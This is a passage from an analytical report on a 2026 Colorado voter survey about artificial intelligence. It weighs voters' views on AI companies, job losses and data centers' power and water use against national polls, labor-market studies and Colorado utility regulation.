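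The order is believable. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were divided over whether AI does more good or harm in health care, but more of them saw harm than good in education and in their daily lives. Patients usually encounter medical AI through a doctor, which may reassure them. Some people can also judge from experience, since one in five adults uses chatbots for medical advice, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

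Respondents' views of AI's effect on social media may partly reflect their views of social media itself. In a Pew survey that Stewart and Tanner cite, 64% of Americans already thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country. People who believe that have good reason to expect social media to get worse when AI can produce millions of convincing posts and videos. They have the same reason to expect AI to harm elections, which voters increasingly follow on social media.

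### The reasons voters wrote down

Voters who dislike AI gave a wide range of reasons in their own words. According to Wilson, they wrote about:

- the environmental costs of large data centers
- declining skills and too much reliance on AI
- job losses
- distrust of the companies building AI, such as Facebook and Google
- incorrect results from AI systems

A man in Boulder called generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) "completely useless" and believed it discouraged critical thinking and learning in people of all ages.

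Supporters wrote about working more efficiently, doing things beyond their own training and staying ahead of countries like China. A woman in Arapahoe County said she learned more with AI and used her time better. She thought another country would lead in AI if the United States didn't, and said she "would rather be at the front instead of behind."

Apart from the reasons about China, supporters mostly cite AI's benefits to them personally, while many critics cite its effects on everyone. So the two sides often don't contradict each other. The woman in Arapahoe County can be right about her own productivity even if the critics are right about water or jobs. The claims about accuracy are harder to reconcile, but a tool can save time on one task and make mistakes on another.

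The argument about China has less support than politicians' use of it might suggest. In national polling by the Pew Research Center, 43% of Americans considered US leadership in AI extremely or very important, and most thought China was already more advanced. People can also want the US to stay ahead of China and still dislike AI.

### Whom voters trust

Ninety-one percent of Coloradans view Mark Zuckerberg of Meta unfavorably, and 82% view Jeff Bezos of Amazon unfavorably. These views extend well beyond one party. Even if the remaining 9% were all Republicans, about 60% of Republicans would still view Zuckerberg unfavorably.

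Sam Altman of OpenAI did better, at 61%, probably because fewer people know who he is. In a national poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on big technology companies, 49% viewed Zuckerberg unfavorably, compared with 30% for Altman. But 44% had no opinion of Altman, compared with 18% for Zuckerberg. Among those with an opinion, the two were much closer, at 60% unfavorable for Zuckerberg and 53% for Altman.

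Ratings of executives also vary a lot from poll to poll. Tech Oversight Project's *National Survey Results* (2025), from a smaller poll the previous June, put Zuckerberg's unfavorable rating at 74%, 25 points higher than in the later poll. The Colorado survey's 91% is well above both. He is clearly unpopular in the state, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

People who dislike an executive may still like the company. Climate Power's national polling from December 2025 found that 76% of Americans viewed Amazon favorably and 62% viewed Facebook favorably. For OpenAI, 29% had a favorable view, 36% had an unfavorable view, and the rest didn't know enough to say. Amazon's customers may know it for its deliveries and never think about Jeff Bezos, while OpenAI has had only a few years to build goodwill.

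CNBC asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI, and published the results two weeks before Magellan's interviews began. Most respondents chose "don't trust" for each of the nine executives listed. The figure was 81% for Alex Karp of the data analysis company Palantir, 71% for Zuckerberg, 70% for Elon Musk and 69% for Altman (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%.

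The CNBC figures probably make the executives look more distrusted than they are. TechSpot reports that 31% trusted Altman, 30% trusted Musk and 29% trusted Zuckerberg. Each of these adds up to exactly 100% with the "don't trust" figure, so nobody was counted as not knowing. That would explain why fewer people trusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic (24%) than Zuckerberg, since 79% of Americans in Climate Power's poll hadn't heard enough about Anthropic to have an opinion of it. It would also explain why Altman and Zuckerberg were only 2 points apart among young Americans but 30 points apart in Colorado.

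Some Coloradans who viewed AI unfavorably wrote that they distrust AI companies, and this distrust is common nationally. In a Pew survey, about six in ten adults weren't confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In a Gallup poll, only 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly.

Amodei largely agrees with this account of the problem. In an August post quoted by Common Dreams (2026), he called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. He doubted that public relations could fix it but thought that "actually curing cancer" might. The Colorado results give his view some support, since voters there are most hopeful about AI in medicine.

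Majorities of Colorado voters also don't trust local governments or school districts to use AI. Low confidence in government may be part of the reason. In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. But Pew asked about regulating AI rather than using it, and people often view their local government more favorably than the federal government.

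For schools, the fear that AI makes learning harder is probably more important. Parents have much less to worry about when a district uses AI to plan bus routes than when it lets AI grade essays. Flaherty describes the survey's question as asking about comfort with adopting AI, so a district would need to ask about particular uses to learn which ones parents would accept.

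## Will AI eliminate jobs, as 77% of the voters expect?

AI has very probably eliminated some American jobs already, mainly because companies have hired fewer young people for work that AI can do. In that narrow sense, the 77% are right. But the country has more jobs than it had in early 2023, and few people have lost theirs to AI. The data so far can't show whether AI will eventually reduce the total number of jobs.

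Magellan asked voters about the effect of AI on jobs, but the 77% figure doesn't show how many jobs they expect AI to eliminate, or when. Wilson writes that majorities expect job losses for future generations, which suggests that many respondents were thinking well beyond the next year or two. The other 23% may include voters who expect AI to create jobs, voters who expect it to make no difference, and voters who don't know, so they shouldn't all be counted as optimists.

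### Three beliefs about jobs

Someone who expects AI to eliminate jobs could believe any of these:

- AI will remove some jobs.
- AI will leave fewer jobs in total, because new work won't make up for the losses.
- AI will cost them their own job.

The 77% would include a nurse in Pueblo who expects AI to replace call center workers, even if she also expects hospitals to hire more people than the call centers lose and feels safe in her own job.

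Some professional forecasters would agree with her. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They also estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 million to 16 million) may need to move to new ones.

In national polls, agreement falls as the question becomes more personal. Pew's June survey had the closest question to one about total employment, and 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs. Also in June, half of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they feared that they or someone in their household could eventually lose a job to AI, according to the Colorado Star's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. In the Axios Harris poll, only 42% of even Generation Z expected AI to harm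 their own prospects.

These questions aren't strictly comparable. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is raised by the word "could", since it's easier to agree that AI could cost someone a job than that it will, and by the fact that many households have more than one worker. The share of Americans who expect to lose their own job is therefore probably well under half, and Colorado is unlikely to be very different.

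### The job market in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is low by historical standards. The government estimates the rate by interviewing a sample of households each month and dividing the number of people looking for work by the number who have a job or are looking for one.

The unemployment rate can't show why people are out of work. It also leaves out people who have given up looking and counts a computer science graduate working in a coffee shop as employed.

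Employers' figures were weaker. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. The government also lowered its payroll figures for September and October by a combined 78,000.

However, layoffs remained rare. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of all employees, and hired 5.4 million. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs call this a "low-hire, low-fire" job market. It is comfortable for people who already have jobs but frustrating for those looking for their first.

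### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, including only those that companies announced and attributed to AI. That averages about 5,000 a month, equal to 0.3% of all layoffs in September. The total is equivalent to roughly one in 750 American jobs.

The count could be too low, because it leaves out companies that stop hiring or let a team shrink as people leave. It could also be too high, because executives may prefer to blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales, and some companies cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a separate count of announced layoffs, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

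Challenger's monthly figures are a good reason for caution. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May, about 40% of all the cuts they announced, but for only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers surely didn't fall that sharply in five months. A few large companies can dominate a month's total, and blaming AI may also have become less fashionable. The counts are much better evidence that these layoffs happen than of how many jobs AI has removed.

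Using a model, Goldman estimated as of June that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, more than twice the average number of announced layoffs. The bank sees this effect in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Outside manufacturing, industries that use more AI also have weaker job growth, although some of them may have been slowing for other reasons.

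The effect may be spreading. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an August report in which Goldman called the impact "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers." In a late October memo, Goldman described it as increasingly visible in finance, telecommunications and administrative services too.

AI-related layoffs can substantially harm the people who lose their jobs. Goldman found that workers aged 35 and older suffered most after these layoffs, and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

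### The missing white-collar jobs

A much larger number comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. There are about 31.9 million of these jobs, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend.

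Most of these 1.5 million people didn't lose a job. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the rest of the gap is largely growth that didn't happen. The researchers say companies never hired the missing workers. Over the same period, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, so total employment rose by 3.7 million.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend line. If the trend for white-collar job growth since 2019 were a quarter of a percentage point lower each year, the estimate of missing jobs would fall by about 600,000. Nobody can observe the correct trend, because it depends on how many people companies would have hired without AI, the pandemic or the rise in interest rates.

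The researchers mention two other possible causes. Companies hired unusually many office workers during the pandemic and may not have needed to replace those who left, and higher interest rates make expansion more expensive.

The timing supports these explanations for at least the early part of the decline. White-collar employment started falling only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganized any work around it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (February 2026) similarly points out that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services normally add jobs steadily outside recessions, but began losing them long before AI threatened widespread job losses.

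Irwin and Brown include one result that points more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, the share had barely changed.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that AI is eliminating jobs concerns workers in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of workers through June 2026, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work AI can do. Software engineering and customer service are both highly exposed.

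Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% is a decline relative to less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs that have disappeared. Suppose that employment of young people started at 100 in both groups and grew to 110 in the less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed occupations would then be 0.81 × 110, or about 89, a fall of 11%. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown to 123, employment in the exposed ones would have hardly fallen.

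Several details make AI a plausible cause:

- The gap is growing. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put it at 16%.
- The losses are mostly in occupations where AI does tasks in place of people. Where it mainly helps people do their work, employment is flat or rising.
- The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, or when they allow for remote work and rising interest rates.
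- The 2025 version also allowed for changes that affect a whole company, so a bad year at a few big employers can't explain the result.

But the researchers don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations also began before generative AI.

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for a broader effect and, in its analysis of October 14, 2026, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

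The lab mainly tracks the occupational mix, the share of workers in each type of job. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI should be shrinking. When the lab first published its results in October 2025, its researchers reported for Brookings that the shares in high, medium and low exposure jobs had stayed very steady since ChatGPT's release. The overall mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but Fortune (2025) noted that most of the shifts were already under way in 2021.

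The Yale and ADP results are compatible. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found no widespread job displacement, and the 19% gap applies to a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 are roughly 7% of the workforce. If a third of them work in exposed occupations (a guess), a 19% gap comes to about half a percent of all jobs, which is easy to miss in a study of the whole workforce.

Hiring also changes the occupational mix slowly. If a company with 20 programmers stops recruiting graduates but keeps its existing staff, it will still have nearly 20 programmers a year later. New graduates would feel the effect immediately, even though the mix could take a decade to change.

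The data differ as well. Yale relies on the government's monthly household survey, which represents the whole workforce but reaches few young programmers in any one month. ADP's records include far more of them, but only at companies that use ADP, and those companies may not be typical.

Two September 2026 papers on recent graduates disagree in a similar way. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell 5 points and earnings fell 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the household survey and found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they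 included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

Part of the explanation is probably that Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, including those in nursing and teaching, so it can miss a problem among programmers. Their measure also can't detect people who settle for worse-paid work. When they did look at exposure by occupation, unemployment in 2026 was somewhat related to whether the work could be done remotely. So remote work may explain some of what people blame on AI, although the gap in the ADP data remains after allowing for it.

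### What this means for Colorado

Colorado has about 3 million jobs, just under 2% of the national total. If its share of the national figures were proportional, the state would have had about 4,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023 and would be missing about 28,000 white-collar jobs.

The state's real share is probably somewhat higher. More than 40% of its adults over 25 have a bachelor's degree, compared with a little over a third nationally, and the Denver and Boulder areas have many software, engineering and professional services firms. AI has the most uses in those kinds of work.

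Even so, the 77% are mostly making a prediction, since very few voters can be speaking from experience. If all 4,000 of those laid-off workers were registered to vote, they would make up about one voter in a thousand, and Magellan's sample of 1,389 would include one or two of them. More voters will have a son or daughter who can't find a first job, or will have watched a chatbot do part of their own work.

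### Will there be fewer jobs in total?

The low layoff rate may not last through the next recession. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Briggs found that companies have automated work and cut staff mostly when the economy slowed. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

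The US has not had a recession since ChatGPT's release. If Briggs is right, all the employment data since then come from the conditions in which automation does the least damage. Goldman doesn't expect a recession in 2027 either, so there may be no data on AI's effect on jobs in a recession for some time.

Briggs forecasts that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. In August 2025, he and Dong had estimated that 6% to 7% could be displaced, within a range of 3% to 14%. Both forecasts assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, and a larger rise would presumably displace more people. Displacement can be temporary, and in June Briggs described the same 9% as workers who would move to new positions.

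If each worker had a 9% risk of losing their job, and the risks were independent, a two-earner household would have about a 17% chance of losing at least one job (1 − 0.91²). On that forecast, the half of Americans who fear for a job in their household have reason to worry, but most of their households would not lose one.

Total employment would fall only if the economy also failed to create enough new work that people can do. It created enough after earlier waves of automation, which is the main argument for McKinsey's more hopeful forecast. The transition could still go badly. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven of the workers who need to change occupations could do so with little or no retraining. The historical argument is also weaker for AI than for earlier machines, because AI may be able to do much of the new work too.

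Dario Amodei of Anthropic made one of the most pessimistic predictions in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The political writer Richard Hanania argued in November 2026 that there was hardly any sign of this, and Amodei has since suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, people may all work on the remaining 10%. At 4.0%, unemployment is far below 10%, but the prediction runs until May 2030, and AI is improving so quickly that a stable job market so far is weak evidence about the next few years.

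## Are voters right about data centers' electricity, water and local benefits?

Voters are right that a large data center uses a lot of electricity and provides few permanent jobs. Their fear of higher electricity bills is reasonable, but whether bills rise depends largely on contract terms that state regulators were still reviewing in October 2026. Their complaint about water is weaker for Colorado as a whole, though one big data center could strain a small town's supply.

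Wilson reports how voters responded to four of Magellan's eight statements about data centers:

- 83% think data centers use too much power.
- 82% think they use too much water.
- There is widespread agreement that they will drive up electricity costs for nearby neighborhoods.
- 16% agree that the benefits to the local economy outweigh the potential impact.

Many opponents also wrote that Colorado is already short of water and generating capacity. A woman in Arapahoe County wanted to be "1,000% sure" that the state had a plan for both.

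Whether data centers use "too much" power and water depends partly on how useful people think AI is. Someone who thinks it is useless will object to any amount, and no measurement can prove that person wrong. But the amounts are still worth knowing.

### Colorado's data centers

Colorado had 68 operating data centers in June 2026 and 17 more proposed or under development, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* (2026). Law Week Colorado's *Data centers in Colorado* gives a count of 57, from the website Data Center Map, compared with 632 in Virginia and 473 in Texas. By that count, Colorado has 1.3% of the country's data centers, slightly less than its share of the population.

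Most of them are small or medium-sized. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Data Center Impacts on Economy and the Environment* calls some of the smaller sites edge data centers. Cloud companies put these close to their users so that data arrives faster.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), which campaigns for lower taxes, estimates that data centers used 3.1% of Colorado's electricity in 2025. The state uses roughly 57 million megawatt-hours a year, so data centers used about 1.8 million, equal to a constant draw of about 200 megawatts. The group published its estimate to rebut critics of data centers, so it had no reason to overstate the share.

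The best-known new project is CoreSite's, in the Globeville-Elyria-Swansea area of north Denver. The Colorado Sun (2026), an online newspaper, reported on June 18 that it would draw 65 to 75 MW when all three phases are complete, and that the first phase would use about 18 MW. It takes its power from the grid of Xcel Energy, the state's largest utility. If it ran at 75 MW all year, it would use:

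75 MW × 8,760 hours = 657,000 megawatt-hours

The average Colorado home uses roughly 700 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, or 8.4 megawatt-hours a year, according to federal statistics. At full capacity, CoreSite would use as much electricity as about 78,000 Colorado homes, more than a fifth of the households in Denver. The first phase alone would use as much as about 19,000 homes. Actual use will be lower, since the site won't always run at full capacity. Measured in average American homes, the full-site figure would be 60,000. Colorado homes use less electricity than average because most heat with gas and they need less air conditioning than homes in the South.

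The CoreSite building uses as much power as 78,000 homes, but it is small compared with the projects that make national news. The Sun describes Oracle's Project Jupiter in southern New Mexico, which would have 2,500 MW of its own generation, about as much as the state's entire existing grid. A project near the Great Salt Lake in Utah could use up to 9,000 MW, or 120 times as much as CoreSite. Colorado has no project of that size, though some voters may have pictured one when they answered Magellan's questions.

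The Colorado Renewable Energy Society's *Hyperscale Data Center Policy Statement and Educational Resource* (2026) lists QTS in Aurora and CoreSite as hyperscale data centers, along with planned projects in Colorado Springs and Windsor. The developer Monarch Energy is also preparing a site in Morgan County, northeast of Denver.

### How much more power will Colorado need?

The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in April that Xcel expects to need 950 MW of new generation over five years for data centers and other very large customers. These customers account for two-thirds of the new demand Xcel forecasts. The 950 MW is enough for about 13 projects the size of CoreSite.

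Xcel's forecast of 950 MW is uncertain because developers often ask several utilities for power and build wherever they can get it first. In one six-month period in 2024 and 2025, seven potential data center customers withdrew requests to Xcel totaling 4,000 MW, while more than a dozen new prospects asked for 3,500 MW. Both totals are several times the forecast, so a few developers' decisions could make it much too high or too low.

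Xcel also has a reason to lean toward high forecasts. A regulated utility earns a return on the plants and lines it builds, so its profits tend to grow with its construction budget. *Xcel Energy rolls out $70B, 5-year capital plan focused on renewables* (Penrod, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend $70 billion over five years across all the states it serves. In Colorado, Xcel asked to add up to 14,000 MW of power plants at a cost of $22 billion. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission, which regulates Xcel's rates and investments, approved only about 6,000 MW because it worried that the data centers might never arrive.

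Some of the 6,000 MW will replace a coal-fired unit in Pueblo that is due to close by the start of 2031, rather than serve data centers. Still, the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *JTS Phase 1 Written Decision Summary* (2025) describes Xcel's need for new resources as "unprecedented", so the voters who wrote about a capacity crisis had some reason to.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

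A utility adds up its yearly costs, including a return on its investments, and divides them among its customers through its rates. Most of these costs are fixed. A power line, for example, costs the same to own however much it is used.

A new data center brings in more sales to share the fixed costs, but it may also force the utility to build. Suppose that a utility has costs of $1,000 million a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so the average price is $100. A data center then asks for 1 million megawatt-hours a year. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the fact that homes and businesses pay different rates.)

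| What happens | Yearly costs | Megawatt-hours sold | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1,000 million | 10 million | $100 |
| Serving it adds $60 million in costs | $1,060 million | 11 million | $96 |
| Serving it adds $150 million in costs | $1,150 million | 11 million | $105 |
| The utility spends the $150 million, but the data center never opens | $1,150 million | 10 million | $115 |

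Other customers gain if the data center costs less than $100 per megawatt-hour to serve, and lose if it costs more. They lose most when the utility builds for a customer who never comes. That would add $126 to the annual bill of a home that uses 8.4 megawatt-hours a year.

Some evidence supports the hopeful case. Sarah Montalbano of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis covering 2019 to 2025. It found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall in the states where demand grew fastest, such as North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska.

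Colorado can't count on the same result. Cheap electricity attracts large customers, so low prices may be both a cause and an effect of the growth.

The fast-growing states may also have had spare capacity in their power plants and lines, while Xcel says it has to build more. Neuman (2026), in *AI data centers*, reported for NPR that it is hard to tell how much households pay for this construction and how much they benefit from it.

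Voters are probably wrong about one detail, that a data center's neighbors will bear the cost. Xcel charges households the same rates throughout its Colorado territory, so a family next door to CoreSite would see the same rate change as one 50 miles away. The belief makes more sense in Colorado Springs, where the city owns the utility and its customers can't share costs with the rest of the state. City planners there have approved a data center of roughly 50 MW in a former Intel chip factory (Bavto, 2026).

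Coloradans' electricity bills are already rising, mostly for stated reasons other than data centers. In November 2025, Xcel asked for another $356 million a year to cover infrastructure upgrades, wildfire prevention and renewable energy, according to the Colorado Public Utilities Commission. A settlement proposed in June would reduce the increase to $225 million, which The Colorado Sun (2026) still called Xcel's largest ever. The average household's monthly bill would rise by $6.13 to $110.81. Someone who gets a higher bill in the same month they see a news story about data centers could easily connect the two.

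### What regulators have decided

In its November 2025 decision, the commission rejected the idea that existing customers should bear the risk if data centers don't arrive or don't pay their full costs. Xcel can no longer count customers of 50 MW or more in its forecasts until they have signed a contract. Xcel had wanted the rule to start at 100 MW, which would have exempted a project of CoreSite's size.

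The commission also ordered Xcel to write a special tariff, or set of rates and terms, for these customers. Xcel filed its proposal in April 2026. The main terms are:

- The customer pays for the new generation it needs and for the lines that connect it to the grid.
- The contract lasts at least 15 years.
- The customer pays for at least 80% of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less.
- A customer who leaves early pays all the remaining minimum bills.
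- The customer puts down a security deposit equal to six months of operations.

These terms address the worst case in the table, in which a utility builds for a data center that never opens. Consumer advocates liked them. Joseph Pereira, director of the state's Office of the Utility Consumer Advocate, called the plan a good framework, and Danny Katz of the consumer group CoPIRG said the commission should now "check Xcel's math."

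Courtney Fieldman of the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project, a nonprofit, objects in *Answer Testimony of Courtney C. Fieldman* (2026) that a data center could reserve a lot of capacity, wait for Xcel to build new lines, and then cut its reservation on 24 months' notice. That would reduce its minimum bill and exit fee but not the cost of the lines.

The tariff does charge for such a cut, which addresses part of her objection. Suppose a data center with a minimum bill of $800,000 a month halves its reservation with ten years left. It would owe a one-time payment of $48 million (the $400,000 difference for 120 months) plus $48 million in future minimum bills, the same $96 million total it owed before the cut. Making the cut in several steps wouldn't lower the total either.

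Fieldman's stronger argument is that the minimum bills may be too low to begin with. In one case Xcel modeled, with 2,000 MW of reserved capacity, strengthening the grid would cost about $124 million a year, while standard transmission charges would bring in about $95 million. If Xcel's 1.6 million Colorado customers shared the $29 million gap equally, each would pay about $18 a year. Xcel says it will charge large customers at least the full extra cost of serving them, and the modeled case assumes more than twice the 950 MW it expects. But transmission lines last for decades, so other customers could have to pay some of the cost when a 15-year contract ends.

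The 50 MW threshold leaves another gap. *Answer Testimony of Alexander Squires Lopez* (2026) argues for 20 MW, partly because a body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid proposed that figure in April for registering data centers. The same body had warned that a single cutoff encourages developers to build just below it. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter* (2026) notes that Xcel's terms may also apply to some new customers between 20 and 50 MW. They would not apply to customers who requested service before the tariff takes effect, probably including CoreSite.

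None of this was final when Magellan surveyed voters. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission had suspended the tariff for review, and its *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026) admitted Google, Walmart, the cities of Denver and Boulder, and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, as parties to the case. In October, campaigners were still using the *LLT Public Comment Toolkit* (2026) to coach people on how to comment.

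Minnesota, where Xcel is also a major utility, is further along. State law requires very large customers to pay the full costs they create, and the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission strengthened Xcel's tariff before approving it. Even so, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office warned in October that a Google data center could cost Xcel's other customers billions of dollars (*Attorney General Ellison's office raises concerns about energy costs and transparency*, 2026). The office is one side of a dispute, but its warning suggests that a rule against shifting costs doesn't settle how to calculate them.

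### Water

In Colorado College's 2026 poll of eight Western states, *Mountain West Voters Show Growing Concerns Over Public Land Protections*, 80% of voters called data centers a threat to water quality and supply.

A data center's water use depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. In evaporative cooling, water absorbs heat as it turns to vapor and drifts away, so the operator has to keep adding more. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid, which picks up heat from the chips and releases it to the outside air through radiators, usually with help from fans and refrigeration machines. This takes very little water after the first filling but uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially on hot days.

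A rough upper estimate for an evaporative system comes from physics. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 1.5 liters of evaporated water, and nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. For a 75 MW data center running all year:

657 million kilowatt-hours × 1.5 liters = about 990 million liters, or 260 million gallons

That is about 800 acre-feet. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) It would irrigate about 320 acres of alfalfa, and is less than half a percent of what Denver's water utility delivers in a typical year. Even with the common type of cooling that uses the most water, a data center that uses as much electricity as 78,000 homes would use as much water as about 2,000 homes on Colorado's Front Range.

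Power plants use water too. A modern gas plant typically evaporates about 200 gallons for each megawatt-hour it generates, and a coal plant about three times as much, while wind turbines and solar panels use almost none. If gas plants supplied all 657,000 megawatt-hours, they would evaporate another 130 million gallons, half as much as the data center's cooling. Coal plants would use more water than the data center.

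Closed loops still save water overall. If a closed loop raises a data center's electricity use by 15% and the power comes from gas, it adds about 30 gallons of water use per megawatt-hour at the power plant and saves up to 400 gallons at the data center. The main drawback is higher demand for power, which voters also object to.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance estimates that data centers accounted for 0.1% of Colorado's total water consumption in 2025. Farms use more than 80%. The estimate is based on a count of sites and general figures for data centers' water use, not on Colorado meter readings. It could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but even triple the estimate would be 0.3%.

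Better figures are hard to get. El Semanario (2026), a Denver newspaper, reports that some companies refuse to disclose their energy or water use, saying that disclosure would help competitors. Voters who distrust these companies have little reason to assume that the undisclosed figures are low.

The 2026 drought makes the worry more reasonable than it looks from the percentages. In a dry year, a city can restrict lawn watering and a farmer can leave a field unplanted, but a data center with evaporative cooling needs the most water on the hottest days and can't easily go without. Location also matters, because 800 acre-feet is minor for Denver but could be a large part of the supply for a town of 5,000. Howard Geller, who founded the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project, expects that a hyperscale developer in Colorado would look for cheap land and buy water rights from a farmer or rancher.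 The farm or ranch would then lose that water, even though the state's total use might hardly change.

### Jobs, taxes and the industry's case

The Data Center Coalition argues that data centers bring long-term investment, high-wage jobs and tax revenue, especially to rural and industrial areas that need them. Dan Diorio, its vice president of state policy, told the Sun that local moratoriums signal that an area is "closed for business", and not only to data centers. He expects the investment to go to neighboring states instead. He says the industry is committed to being a good neighbor on power and water, and that data center companies and their customers accounted for half of the corporate market for wind and solar power in 2024.

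Montalbano adds that data centers can help the grid when companies deploy them correctly, and that Colorado could lose $3 billion to $4 billion of investment over ten years. That figure comes from a failed 2025 bill. Averaged over the decade, the investment would be less than 0.1% of the state's yearly economic output, though it would matter much more to the few places where the data centers were built.

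The claim about jobs is true mainly of construction. El Semanario reports that even massive data centers often employ fewer than 100 people once built. Oracle promises more than 1,000 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones at Project Jupiter, where it proposes to spend $165 billion. Even with 900 permanent jobs, that would be more than $180 million per job.

Tax revenue is the industry's better argument. A data center can pay a lot of property tax because its equipment is expensive, and it adds no children to local schools and little traffic. The revenue could be valuable in Pueblo, which will lose taxes when its coal unit closes. Black Hills Energy, the local utility, proposed temporary discounts for large new customers. The city and county both supported the plan, and the commission approved it in April with protections for other customers.

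Tax incentives can offset much of the gain. One of the bills that died in the legislature in 2026 would have given data center builders tax breaks for decades, and The Colorado Sun reported that analysts expected it to raise taxes for poor Coloradans. Colorado's state sales tax is 2.9%, so exempting $1 billion of servers would cost the state $29 million. If the data center employed 100 people at $100,000 each, it would take more than 60 years for their state income tax to make up for that, and companies replace servers every few years, so the exemption would apply again. But an exemption costs the state nothing if the company would otherwise have built in Wyoming. Economists argue about these deals so much because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the exemption.

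Without that tax break, a project that covers its own grid costs could well be a good deal for the town that collects its property tax. The 16% who see more benefit than harm may have had such a project in mind. But most of what people gain from AI doesn't depend on where the computers are, since a Coloradan can use a chatbot just as well if it runs in Texas.

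## How firm is the opposition to data centers, and what changes it?

The opposition in Colorado looks fairly firm. Three quarters of voters oppose data centers anywhere in the state, and a majority want construction bans. In other polls, support rises when the question includes a promise of clean power, lower bills or money for schools. But people answering a poll can assume those promises will be kept, and in a real dispute many residents don't trust the developer to keep them.

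### Distance from home

Magellan asked about construction at four distances from the voter's home. Flaherty and Wilson give these levels of opposition:

- 75% anywhere in Colorado
- 82% in the voter's city or town
- 86% in the voter's neighborhood

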